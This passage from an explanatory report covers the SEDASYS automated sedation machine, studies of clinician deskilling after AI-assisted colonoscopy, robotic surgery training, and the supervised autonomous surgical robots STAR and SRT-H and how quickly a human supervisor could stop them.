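| Average low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
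| Patients with low oxygen, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Patients with low oxygen, upper endoscopy | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92 | 76 |
| Patients with deeper sedation than intended, both procedures | 12 of 496 (2.4%) | 5 of 504 (1.0%) |

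SEDASYS clearly did better on the main outcome in colonoscopy, while the difference in upper endoscopy could be due to chance. It did not reduce the number of pauses in breathing, but fewer of them led to low blood oxygen. The extra oxygen given with SEDASYS may explain this, since the usual-sedation group was guaranteed only 2 litres a minute.

The size of the benefit depended heavily on where patients had their colonoscopies. Two centres treated about a fifth of the usual-sedation patients but accounted for roughly four-fifths of that group's total low-oxygen score. Even after excluding those two centres, the FDA found that the advantage of SEDASYS remained statistically significant.

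The trial changed both the drug and how it was given, so it cannot show how much the automation contributed. It also had no group in which an anaesthetist gave propofol, the expensive service that SEDASYS was supposed to replace. The results favour SEDASYS over midazolam with an opioid for colonoscopy, but do not establish whether it was as safe as an anaesthetist.

Sedation was deeper than intended more than twice as often with SEDASYS. This happened only 17 times in total, so the difference could be due to chance, but it was in the direction that worried anaesthetists. No SEDASYS patient died or went to hospital, but with 496 patients the true rate of these events could still have been as high as about one in 165.

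### Rejection, then approval with conditions

Ethicon applied for approval in March 2008. In May 2009, an FDA panel of outside experts voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions, including a requirement that one person handle only sedation. But in February 2010 the FDA told Ethicon that the device was not approvable because the evidence did not give reasonable assurance of safety, according to The Hospitalist. Europe and Canada approved it three months later.

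The FDA objected that some patients had become too deeply sedated and that nobody had tested whether Ethicon's training would teach staff to rescue such patients. The company appealed, and the agency agreed to put the dispute before an advisory committee, according to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011). The FDA cancelled the committee meeting planned for December 2011.

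SEDASYS was approved in May 2013 for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease, the first two classes in the American Society of Anesthesiologists' grading of patients' health. The person giving the sedation needed special training and could not help with the examination. An anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist also had to be on site and immediately available.

Ethicon could get that last restriction lifted through two further studies. The first would record how staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place. The study was a good test for automation complacency, a real risk with a machine that responded to low oxygen by itself.

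The second study would start with 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would be enough to keep the restriction.

Neither study answered its question. Ethicon gave SEDASYS to only a handful of hospitals and withdrew it in March 2016, and the FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated. Few machines were in use, and a 2015 recall covered just 14 units, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2374-2015*. The plastic of the control unit had degraded after staff used disinfecting methods that were not in the instructions. Ethicon denied that safety concerns played any part in the withdrawal.

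### Why hospitals did not buy it

Gapinski (2016) interviewed users and anaesthesia professionals shortly after the withdrawal. SEDASYS cost $150 to $200 per case, against $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional, which should have made it easy to sell, but the savings often went to the insurer rather than the hospital. US insurers typically paid the hospital and gastroenterologist one combined sum for a colonoscopy, including drugs and equipment, and paid the anaesthesia professional separately. If a hospital used SEDASYS instead, the insurer saved the anaesthesia fee and the hospital paid for the machine's disposable parts. The machine itself could cost up to $200,000.

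Loma Linda University Medical Center in California at first used SEDASYS for every eligible colonoscopy patient. It later reserved the machine for patients who were hard to sedate by other methods, because of the cost of the disposables and the longer set-up. Michael Volk, its head of gastroenterology, still thought the machine improved safety and satisfaction for those patients. This suggests that cost and set-up time could limit use even where doctors trusted the machine.

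The approval conditions further weakened the financial case for SEDASYS, because a hospital still had to have an anaesthesia professional on site and many colonoscopy patients were too ill to qualify. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, said it was unclear how close the professional had to be. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist who ran anaesthesia services for a South Carolina hospital group, suspected that hospitals also feared lawsuits.

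Mahmoud and Mason put more weight on the design. They blame the machine's inability to deepen sedation, its limit of moderate sedation, and a dosing schedule too slow for busy endoscopy units. These precautions made the machine safer but less useful. In the early feasibility studies, procedures took about seven minutes on average, so a three-minute starting dose was a substantial delay. Patients woke up sooner afterwards, but this would not free the examination room any sooner if they recovered elsewhere.

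Anaesthetists' opposition probably mattered too. Their groups had raised safety concerns before the 2010 rejection, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) lists the American Society of Anesthesiologists' campaign as one reason for the slow uptake, though the society backed down once the FDA limited the machine to routine procedures.

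The anesthesiologists had an obvious financial interest. The New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015) put their median salary at $277,000 and reported their argument that putting someone to sleep is an art. That argument is weak, because a machine can do a task well without artistry. Their point about rescue skill is much stronger, and the FDA raised it too. In *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) also argued that successful procedures often require deep sedation, which the machine was not meant to provide, and that it might even raise costs.

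Supporters had interests as well. Talmage Egan, an anaesthetist who thought the machine could safely produce moderate sedation, disclosed in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that he had received consulting fees from Ethicon and had a small stake in a related company, Scott Laboratories.

### Justified caution or under-reliance?

The FDA's caution in 2010 looks reasonable. Ethicon wanted people without training in general anaesthesia to use a drug that can cause it, and had not shown that they could rescue a patient. Requiring help on site while collecting more evidence was a sensible compromise, although three years was a long time to reach it.

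Hospitals' rejection of SEDASYS is harder to defend. The best available trial favoured it over midazolam and an opioid for healthy colonoscopy patients, so a hospital that turned it down for patients who would otherwise have had those drugs may have given up a real benefit. This resembles under-reliance, but payment rules may have caused it more than distrust did, and telling doctors to trust the machine would not have changed who paid for the disposables.

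Nobody can say whether refusing SEDASYS was a mistake for patients who would otherwise have had an anaesthetist. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported better efficiency and patient satisfaction. These results are some evidence in its favour, but they do not show how often patients needed rescue or whether an anaesthetist would have prevented the need for it.

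*Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* describes a simpler alternative to the machine, in which nurses gave propofol to low-risk patients using a protocol adapted from computer-assisted sedation. Patients and clinicians were generally more satisfied than with the computer-assisted version. Four patients briefly needed a mask to help them breathe, compared with eight under computer-assisted sedation and three under midazolam and fentanyl, and the researchers considered the complication rates similar. If these results hold up, much of the benefit may have come from propofol and careful dosing rather than automation, and hospitals lost less by rejecting the machine.

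Researchers would need a randomised trial to tell whether refusing SEDASYS was caution or under-reliance. They would assign similar patients to SEDASYS, nurse-given propofol with the same monitoring, an anaesthetist, or midazolam with an opioid, then compare rescues, hospital admissions, unfinished examinations and the total cost to hospital and insurer. If SEDASYS matched the anaesthetist on safety at a lower cost, refusing it would be under-reliance. If it matched only midazolam, or if staff missed alarms, the anaesthetists would have been right. Serious events are so rare that the trial would need many thousands of patients, and a company losing money on a product has little reason to fund one.

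### Machines that can also give more

Automated anaesthesia continued after SEDASYS. Mahmoud and Mason describe target-controlled infusion, in which the clinician chooses a drug concentration and a computer adjusts the pump to reach it. The computer estimates the concentration using a model that includes details such as the patient's age, weight and sex. In its basic form, the system does not measure the patient's response, so the clinician has to watch the patient and change the target. By 2018, target-controlled infusion was routine in many countries, but not in the US.

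A fully closed-loop system also measures the patient's response, such as how deeply unconscious she is, and adjusts the dose to match. Researchers have built such controllers for unconsciousness, pain relief, muscle relaxation, blood pressure and fluids. Mahmoud and Mason list more precise dosing, lower drug use and faster recovery among the possible advantages.

These systems lack the main protection in SEDASYS. If a faulty monitor shows that an unconscious patient is waking, the controller gives her more drug. This may be an acceptable risk in an operating room, because an anaesthetist is usually present and a ventilator may already be breathing for the patient. In an endoscopy room where the patient breathes for herself and the nearest anaesthetist is down the corridor, the same error could stop her breathing before help arrives.

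## Skill loss: what clinicians can still do when the machine is off

Few researchers have measured how well clinicians work when a machine they are used to is off. The best-known attempt, in colonoscopy (a bowel examination), involved software rather than a robot, so the doctor still steered the camera and removed whatever she found.

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks mainly for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so removing them early helps prevent it. Detection software analyses the live video and marks anything that resembles a polyp, for instance with a box. The doctor then decides whether the marked area is a polyp.

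The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done with the AI off at four Polish centres that had installed it in late 2021 for a trial. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors alternated between working with and without it.

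The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before each centre introduced the AI with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI arrived, unaided | After AI arrived, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
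| Examinations that found an adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less focused and less motivated when they have to decide without them. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was running. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, sees the fall in detection as automation bias. But the AI was off during the examinations where detection fell, so the doctors had no suggestion to follow. If the AI caused the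 fall, the doctors had probably got into the habit of waiting for it to mark possible growths, and kept waiting when it was off.

It is unclear how much this would have harmed patients. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these are the ones most likely to become cancer. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after, which shows no sign of harm, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

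### Did the AI cause the fall?

The study was not randomised, and the centres' workload changed halfway through. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload might have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the count covers only diagnostic examinations. Screening examinations had stopped, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall.

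The change in patients is a more serious problem, because people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the second group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, and no adjustment can make up for that missing information.

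The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% doctors had achieved before they had any AI. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that the software only partly made up for it, or the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without AI. The second explanation is simpler, although the difference could also be due to chance.

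The five women among the doctors did about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The women's high early rate may have been partly luck, in which case some decline was likely anyway. Luck could also explain why the centres with the highest early rates fell furthest, but it less naturally explains why rates fell at all four.

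Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. If so, a reminder might be enough to correct the change, whereas rebuilding a lost skill takes practice.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori have since described their study as hypothesis-generating, in a reply to letters about it. If they are right that working with AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, the trials that made AI look so useful may have been affected too. Doctors in those trials also worked with AI on some patients and without it on others, so their unaided examinations may have been worse than ordinary practice. AI would then have looked better partly because it had weakened the doctors' own skills, which is one way that control could gradually pass to machines.

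### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

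| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but this remaining gain nearly disappears when the analysis adjusts for differences between doctors, because those with high rates did most of the final examinations.

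For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. A modest loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate (31% lower odds of finding an adenoma) looks unlikely.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, because it did not help them even when it was on.

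The result for beginners does not rule out skill loss. They gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven beginners also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. The AI was still in use in the other rooms, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that skills suffer during exposure and recover afterwards. But the study was not randomised, and doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons.

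Together, these studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill, though a smaller or temporary loss remains possible. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. It adds that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths, so the benefit is not fully established either.

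The colonoscopy studies' findings about looking carry over to surgery. A surgeon used to an overlay that colours in the bile duct might search for the duct less carefully when the overlay is off. The studies can't show what happens to a surgeon's manual skill, because the doctors still handled the instrument in every examination.

### Why robotic trainees end up watching

Residents are qualified doctors training in a specialty, and they have traditionally learned surgery by helping in operations. A surgeon can't do an open operation alone. The resident starts by holding tissue out of the way, later closes the wound, and gradually takes on harder parts. The senior surgeon teaches her partly because he needs her help.

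A surgeon at a da Vinci console needs much less help from a resident. As Marano and colleagues describe, one surgeon can control the camera, hold tissue taut, cut, seal vessels and stitch from the same seat. Letting a resident take over no longer speeds up the operation and probably slows it down, so the surgeon has to choose to do it for the resident's benefit.

Matt Beane, who teaches technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years studying how robots affect surgical training. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he observed surgery at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. Trainees learned open surgery well by gradually doing more of the work, but in robotic surgery they did too little to learn this way.

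According to UC Santa Barbara, Beane estimates that residents got ten to twenty times less practice, yet they still finished their training licensed to use the robot. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports that some got only five or ten minutes at the controls during an operation. Even then, the senior surgeon might hover over every move and take control away completely (Beane, 2018, *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows*).

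Residents also learn less by watching than they used to. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* explains that residents can see the surgeon's hands in open surgery and laparoscopy. In robotic surgery, they see the instruments move on a screen but can't fully see which hand movements at the console produced them.

During robotic surgery, the resident often stands beside the patient and changes the robot's instruments instead of operating from the console. A surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery says that residents gain very little from doing this all day and dread such cases. These cases may still count as experience in robotic surgery, because "participation" in a training record can mean work at either the bedside or the console.

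### How a minority learned anyway

In IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), Beane describes three ways some residents became good at robotic surgery. Some specialised in robotics very early, often in medical school, and neglected everything else. Others spent their spare minutes on simulators and videos of operations. And some ended up operating with little supervision on procedures at the edge of their ability.

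Beane calls this shadow learning because it bends the norms of medical education. It worked for the people who did it, but it is a bad way to train a profession. A resident struggling with little supervision may learn a lot, but the patient bears the risk. And when a few enthusiasts get most of the console time, their classmates get even less and still graduate.

His evidence is strong on how this happened but weaker on how much it matters. He watched hundreds of operations, which is more convincing than asking surgeons whether they teach well. But he did not follow the graduates' patients, so we can't learn from his study whether those patients had more complications. Some hospitals may also have improved their training since.

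### Second consoles and simulators

With a second console, a trainee sees the same image as her teacher, and they can pass the instruments back and forth. She could start with one easy step and do more each time, but the console doesn't change the teacher's reasons for keeping control. According to InsideHook, Beane never saw a senior surgeon let a resident share control at the same time. Time in a robotic operating room is expensive, which makes it harder for teachers to give some of it to residents.

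Training programmes now try to plan for skill loss. UCSF's curriculum for general surgery residents (2025) sets out separate roles at the bedside and at the console. The bedside role is meant to teach how a robotic operation works from start to finish. That knowledge helps in an emergency, when someone has to move the robot out of the way, but it does not replace practice at the console.

The University of Colorado Anschutz runs a yearly simulation course in which senior residents practise camera control, cutting and stitching while teachers give immediate feedback. Lavanya Easwaran, a fifth-year resident on the course, said that console time was hard to get during routine care, which suggests that the problem Beane described has not gone away.

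Simulators are a sensible place to learn the controls because no patient can be hurt. They are probably less useful for teaching a resident when to stop using the robot, because that depends on judging a patient who is getting worse.

### Finishing the operation by hand

Abandoning the robot often means switching to open surgery, which surgeons call conversion. If a large vessel tears and the surgeon can't control it with the instruments she has, the team moves the robot away, and she makes a long cut and stops the bleeding with her hands. This takes a different skill from operating at the console.

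Residents will also need open surgery skills for difficult patients. Surgeons convert to open surgery when there is bleeding, scarring or confusing anatomy, so the remaining open cases are harder than average. Residents used to learn on simple open operations before doing hard ones. If surgeons now do the simple operations robotically or laparoscopically, a resident may do her first difficult open operation without having done many easy ones.

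The robot isn't the only cause of this, because laparoscopy was already replacing open surgery. But Beane's early specialists are a particular worry. They are the residents hospitals would most like to hire for their robots, yet they may be the least prepared to finish an operation without one because they neglected everything else.

The surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery would first teach open surgery and laparoscopy well, and then the robot. O'Keeffe also regards manual competence as the foundation for any digital help. This is good advice, but residents need open operations to learn from, and a surgeon can hardly give a patient a larger wound for practice when a keyhole operation would suit him just as well. Hospitals could send residents to wherever open operations are still common, or have them rehearse converting to open surgery on simulators and cadavers.

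### Lost, never learned or no longer needed

The Polish doctors could find adenomas before they had AI, so any decline in that ability would be deskilling. The word doesn't fit the many of Beane's residents who never learned robotic surgery properly, though people use it for them too.

The difference affects how to detect the problem. Budzyń and colleagues could compare doctors with their earlier selves. A doctor who has used AI since her first colonoscopy has no earlier unaided rate to compare with, so a hospital that tracked her results would see no decline. It would have to test her without AI against doctors who trained without it.

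In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainees who learn with AI will look for its marks instead of for polyps, and never develop the search habits of good endoscopists. They suggest that trainees regularly work with the AI off and get special teaching on flat, subtle growths called serrated polyps.

There is some evidence that AI can help trainees build skill rather than lose it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The box that the AI draws around a polyp might teach a beginner what to look for. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could explain the result.

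It is sometimes sensible to let a skill go. In another letter on the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation" and compare it with what happened after calculators and autopilots were introduced. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can pay more attention to folds of the bowel that the camera hasn't reached, where software can't mark anything. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is absent, faulty or misleading. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule practice with it switched off.

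### When some loss is acceptable

Even if the whole fall in Poland was a real loss of skill, patients could still benefit overall, provided the AI finds enough extra adenomas when it is on. The table shows how often the AI would have to be on for overall detection to match the old rate of 28.4%, if unaided detection stayed at 22.4%.

| Assumption about the AI | Detection with AI | AI has to be on for |
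|---|---|---|
| It adds 8.1 points to the doctors' old rate | 36.5% | 43% of examinations |
| It adds 8.1 points to their reduced rate | 30.5% | 74% of examinations |
| It performs as it did in the Polish centres | 25.3% | Not achievable |

Under the first two assumptions, a hospital whose AI almost always works should accept the loss of skill. Under the third, it would have been better off without the AI, even if the software never failed. So the dispute over whether the trials overstated the AI's benefit matters as much as the dispute over deskilling.

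Averages like these are a reasonable guide for colonoscopy, where a software failure only makes the doctor somewhat less likely to find an adenoma, but a poor one for robotic surgery, where surgeons are most likely to abandon the robot when the patient is already in trouble. A surgeon could get better results with the robot in 99 operations and lose the patient in the hundredth because she couldn't finish the operation without it.

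A backup surgeon can help only if the operating surgeon recognizes that something has gone wrong and calls her. She also has to be able to arrive in time and to have done enough open surgery recently to take over. Hospitals need enough backup surgeons to handle a failure that affects more than one operation. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack could suddenly take AI support away from clinicians. If an attack disabled a hospital's robots, several operating rooms might need the same surgeon at once.

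Many hospitals can still rely on older surgeons who learned open surgery before they had a robot. That will work only until those surgeons retire, so their younger colleagues need to practice open surgery while the older ones can still teach them.

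## STAR and SRT-H: robots that operate under supervision

A surgeon using a da Vinci robot controls its instruments until they have to abandon it, but under supervised autonomy the robot makes the movements and the person who may have to take over only watches. Two research robots have operated this way on soft tissue, which shifts and stretches in ways that bone does not. STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, stitched the intestines of live pigs. SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University, did the clipping and cutting for gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs.

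### How STAR plans and places a stitch

After removing a piece of bowel, surgeons have to join the two open ends, a step called anastomosis. Uneven or shallow stitches can let the contents leak into the abdomen, so a machine that places every stitch the same way might help.

Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe the keyhole version of STAR. People do the preparation. A surgeon cuts the bowel, hangs the two ends next to each other with temporary stitches, and the team puts fluorescent markers on the corners. A near-infrared camera can see the markers even through blood, and a second camera measures the shape of the tissue in three dimensions. The robot then works in a cycle:

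1. Software tracks the markers, waits for the pause at the end of a breath and maps the surface.
2. It calculates two plans, one with stitches every 3 millimetres and one with extra stitches at the corners, and discards any plan in which the tool would hit tissue.
3. The operator chooses a plan and approves it.
4. The robot moves to the first point, drives the needle through, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread and pulls the stitch tight.
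5. The camera looks again. If any marker has moved by more than 3 millimetres, the software advises the operator to approve a new plan.

If the needle misses a layer of bowel, the operator shifts the robot's position slightly and has it repeat the stitch.

In step 4, the bowel stays still for about 1.14 seconds at the end of each breath, and the needle takes 0.5 seconds to go through. That is enough time for the robot, but hardly anyone could see a badly aimed needle start to move and stop it within half a second, so any useful human check has to come before the needle fires.

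### How often STAR needed help

In the first experiments on live animals, published in 2016, STAR worked in open surgery on bowel that the team held steady outside the body. It had one type of plan, and the operator had to watch every sub-step. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, a review, says the robot beat human surgeons on a range of tasks, though in a carefully controlled setting. Saeidi and colleagues report that it completed only 57.8% of the stitches in the 2016 experiments without an adjustment.

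For their 2022 experiments, they moved the robot's work inside the abdomen. They compared it with surgeons on artificial bowel, which a motor moved to imitate breathing, and then tested it on four live pigs, with a fifth stitched by hand. In the table, an "extra attempt" means a correction to the needle position for STAR, and putting the needle in and pulling it straight out again for a surgeon.

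| Bowel | Method | Joins | Extra attempts per stitch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | STAR | 5 | 0.17 | 55 minutes |
| Artificial | Da Vinci | 4 | 0.44 | 32 minutes |
| Artificial | Hand-held instruments | 4 | 1.03 | 51 minutes |
| Live pig | STAR | 4 | 0.34 | 62 minutes |
| Live pig | Hand-held instruments | 1 | 0.43 | 26 minutes |

On artificial bowel, STAR also spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did. It was slower than da Vinci, partly because the operator had to approve plans and correct positions.

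STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt on artificial bowel, but only 66% in pigs. The operator had to adjust 29 of the 86 stitches in the pigs, ranging from 4 of 24 in the best animal to 11 of 24 in the worst. The average correction was 3.9 millimetres, more than the planned gap between two stitches. Saeidi and colleagues blame swollen tissue, a tool that bent, leaking gas and the difficulty of positioning the bowel in animals of different sizes, none of which would be unusual in a patient.

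The surgeon who stitched the fifth pig by hand needed more extra attempts per stitch than STAR did, but noticed and corrected each misplaced stitch without help. STAR relied on a supervisor to notice them, and without one, about a third of its stitches in live animals could have stayed in the wrong place.

The robot also had less independence in the pigs, where it scored 66%, than on artificial bowel, where it scored 83%. To protect the animals, the researchers required the operator to fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve each firing of the needle.

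Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making a join that doesn't leak, but their own figures give reason for doubt. A week after surgery, they filled the join in each of five pigs with fluid or gas at pressures up to 1.2 pounds per square inch. The hand-stitched join and two of STAR's four held to that limit, but STAR's other two failed at 0.12 and 0.23. One hand-stitched join is too few to show that either method is better, and healing looked similar in all five pigs.

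One advantage of frequent errors is that an operator who has to correct every third stitch is unlikely to stop paying attention. If a later version got 99 of 100 stitches right, she would have much less to do and could much more easily fall into automation complacency.

### SRT-H: instructions in words

STAR follows rules that engineers wrote for one task. SRT-H uses imitation learning, in which a model is trained on recordings of people doing the work to reproduce the movements they made when the camera showed a similar scene. Kim, Chen and colleagues presented SRT-H in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, also worked on STAR.

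According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the training data consisted of about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset that fits this description, contains about 20 hours of video and instrument movements, and divides the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks. Some demonstrations show the task going well. For others, the person collecting the data deliberately set up an error, such as a gripper in the wrong place, and then showed how to recover.

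The system has two models. The upper model chooses the next task and states it in words. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag that marks whether a correction is needed. The lower model moves the instruments. It receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on, and the task instruction otherwise.

Because the lower model accepts instructions in ordinary language, a person can give them too. DOTmed reports that the researchers tested spoken commands, such as telling the robot to grasp the gallbladder, and small corrections, such as asking it to move its left arm slightly. The design is attractive because a surgeon can fix a small error without taking the controls. But saying such a sentence takes a second or two, so spoken corrections work better when a gripper has stopped in the wrong place than when it is still moving.

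### Eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it completed the phase on all eight without human intervention. According to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation with Zero Help from Humans*, it did all 17 steps each time and corrected itself about six times per procedure.

DOTmed reports that the researchers considered the results on par with those of expert surgeons. The robot was apparently slow, since the team's videos of it run at 5 to 14 times normal speed.

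The self-corrections may be the most impressive part, because a long procedure gives a robot many chances to fail. If each of 17 steps succeeded 95% of the time and any failure ended the attempt, the robot would finish only 42% of procedures. Even at 99% per step, it would finish 84%. In one video the grasper misses the gallbladder, and in another the clip applier overshoots. Both times the upper model issues a correction and the robot continues.

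Eight successes in a row are compatible with a fairly high failure rate. A robot that fails in 30% of procedures has about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The ZME headline also overstates what the robot did. The 17 tasks left out the dissection that leads to the critical view of safety, which is when a surgeon is most likely to confuse the two ducts. They also left out freeing the gallbladder from the liver afterwards. Krieger called the work a proof of concept, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, and the team's next aim was a complete operation.

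The organs were outside the body, so breathing didn't move them and their vessels couldn't bleed. SRT-H coped when the researchers changed the robot's starting position and when they added red dye that looked like blood. But the dye only changed the colour of the scene, whereas blood from a torn artery keeps flowing, covers the target and leaves little time to act. The organs also lacked the inflammation and scarring that make human gallbladders dangerous to operate on.

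These omissions matter particularly for a robot that relies on recovering from its mistakes. It can miss, back away and try again repeatedly on a dead organ, but in a patient some first attempts would do damage that another attempt could not undo.

### Approving a plan and watching choices

STAR's operator sees where the stitches will go before the robot makes any. She can take her time comparing the plan with the tissue, and she can choose the other plan instead. Her approval covers a specific set of points, and if the tissue moves too far, the software prompts her for a new approval. However, she can only choose among plans the software has made.

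SRT-H's supervisor gets no such plan. The upper model picks each task as it goes along, so she has to judge its choices while the robot carries them out. The task instructions are of limited help because they don't specify where to perform the task. In a third video, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes at once when it should clip only one. A supervisor who had read the instruction might have found nothing wrong with it, since the mistake was in the movement.

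The upper model corrected that mistake too, so a supervisor who sees the clip applier heading for both tubes has to decide whether to stop the robot or wait for it to correct itself. At six self-corrections per procedure, the eight tests contained nearly 50 occasions on which waiting turned out fine. A supervisor who watched them all would have learned to wait, and if the robot then failed to correct itself, she would probably stop it later than she would have on her first day.

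STAR's method depends on the tissue staying close to where it was when the operator approved the plan, and each new plan takes time. This suits bowel hanging from temporary stitches, but dissection around an inflamed gallbladder, where every cut reveals something new, would need a new plan every few seconds. A robot that decides as it goes may be the only practical kind for such work, which makes it more important to know how quickly a supervisor could stop it.

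### Half a second to take over

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot moves an instrument towards a bile duct at 10 millimetres per second. The supervisor can first recognise that it is going to the wrong place when it is 5 millimetres away. She then has 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 seconds before it touches the duct.

In that time she has to realise what is happening, decide that the robot won't correct itself and press the stop button, and the robot has to come to a halt. Suppose this takes 1.5 seconds, which is optimistic for someone who has watched a robot work without error for an hour. The instrument would travel 15 millimetres and stop one second after reaching the duct.

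| Speed of the instrument | Time to cover 5 mm | Distance covered in 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm per second | 0.1 seconds | 75 mm |
| 10 mm per second | 0.5 seconds | 15 mm |
| 3.3 mm per second | 1.5 seconds | 5 mm |
| 1 mm per second | 5 seconds | 1.5 mm |

The top row is plausible. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) limited a robot that operated on rabbits to 50 millimetres per second, while the surgeons whose movements it had learned from sometimes exceeded 100. The robot's arms took 85 milliseconds to begin responding to a command. At the speed limit, an arm would move about 4 millimetres in that time. An emergency stop may act faster than an ordinary command, but a person could not make up for a delay of that size by reacting more quickly.

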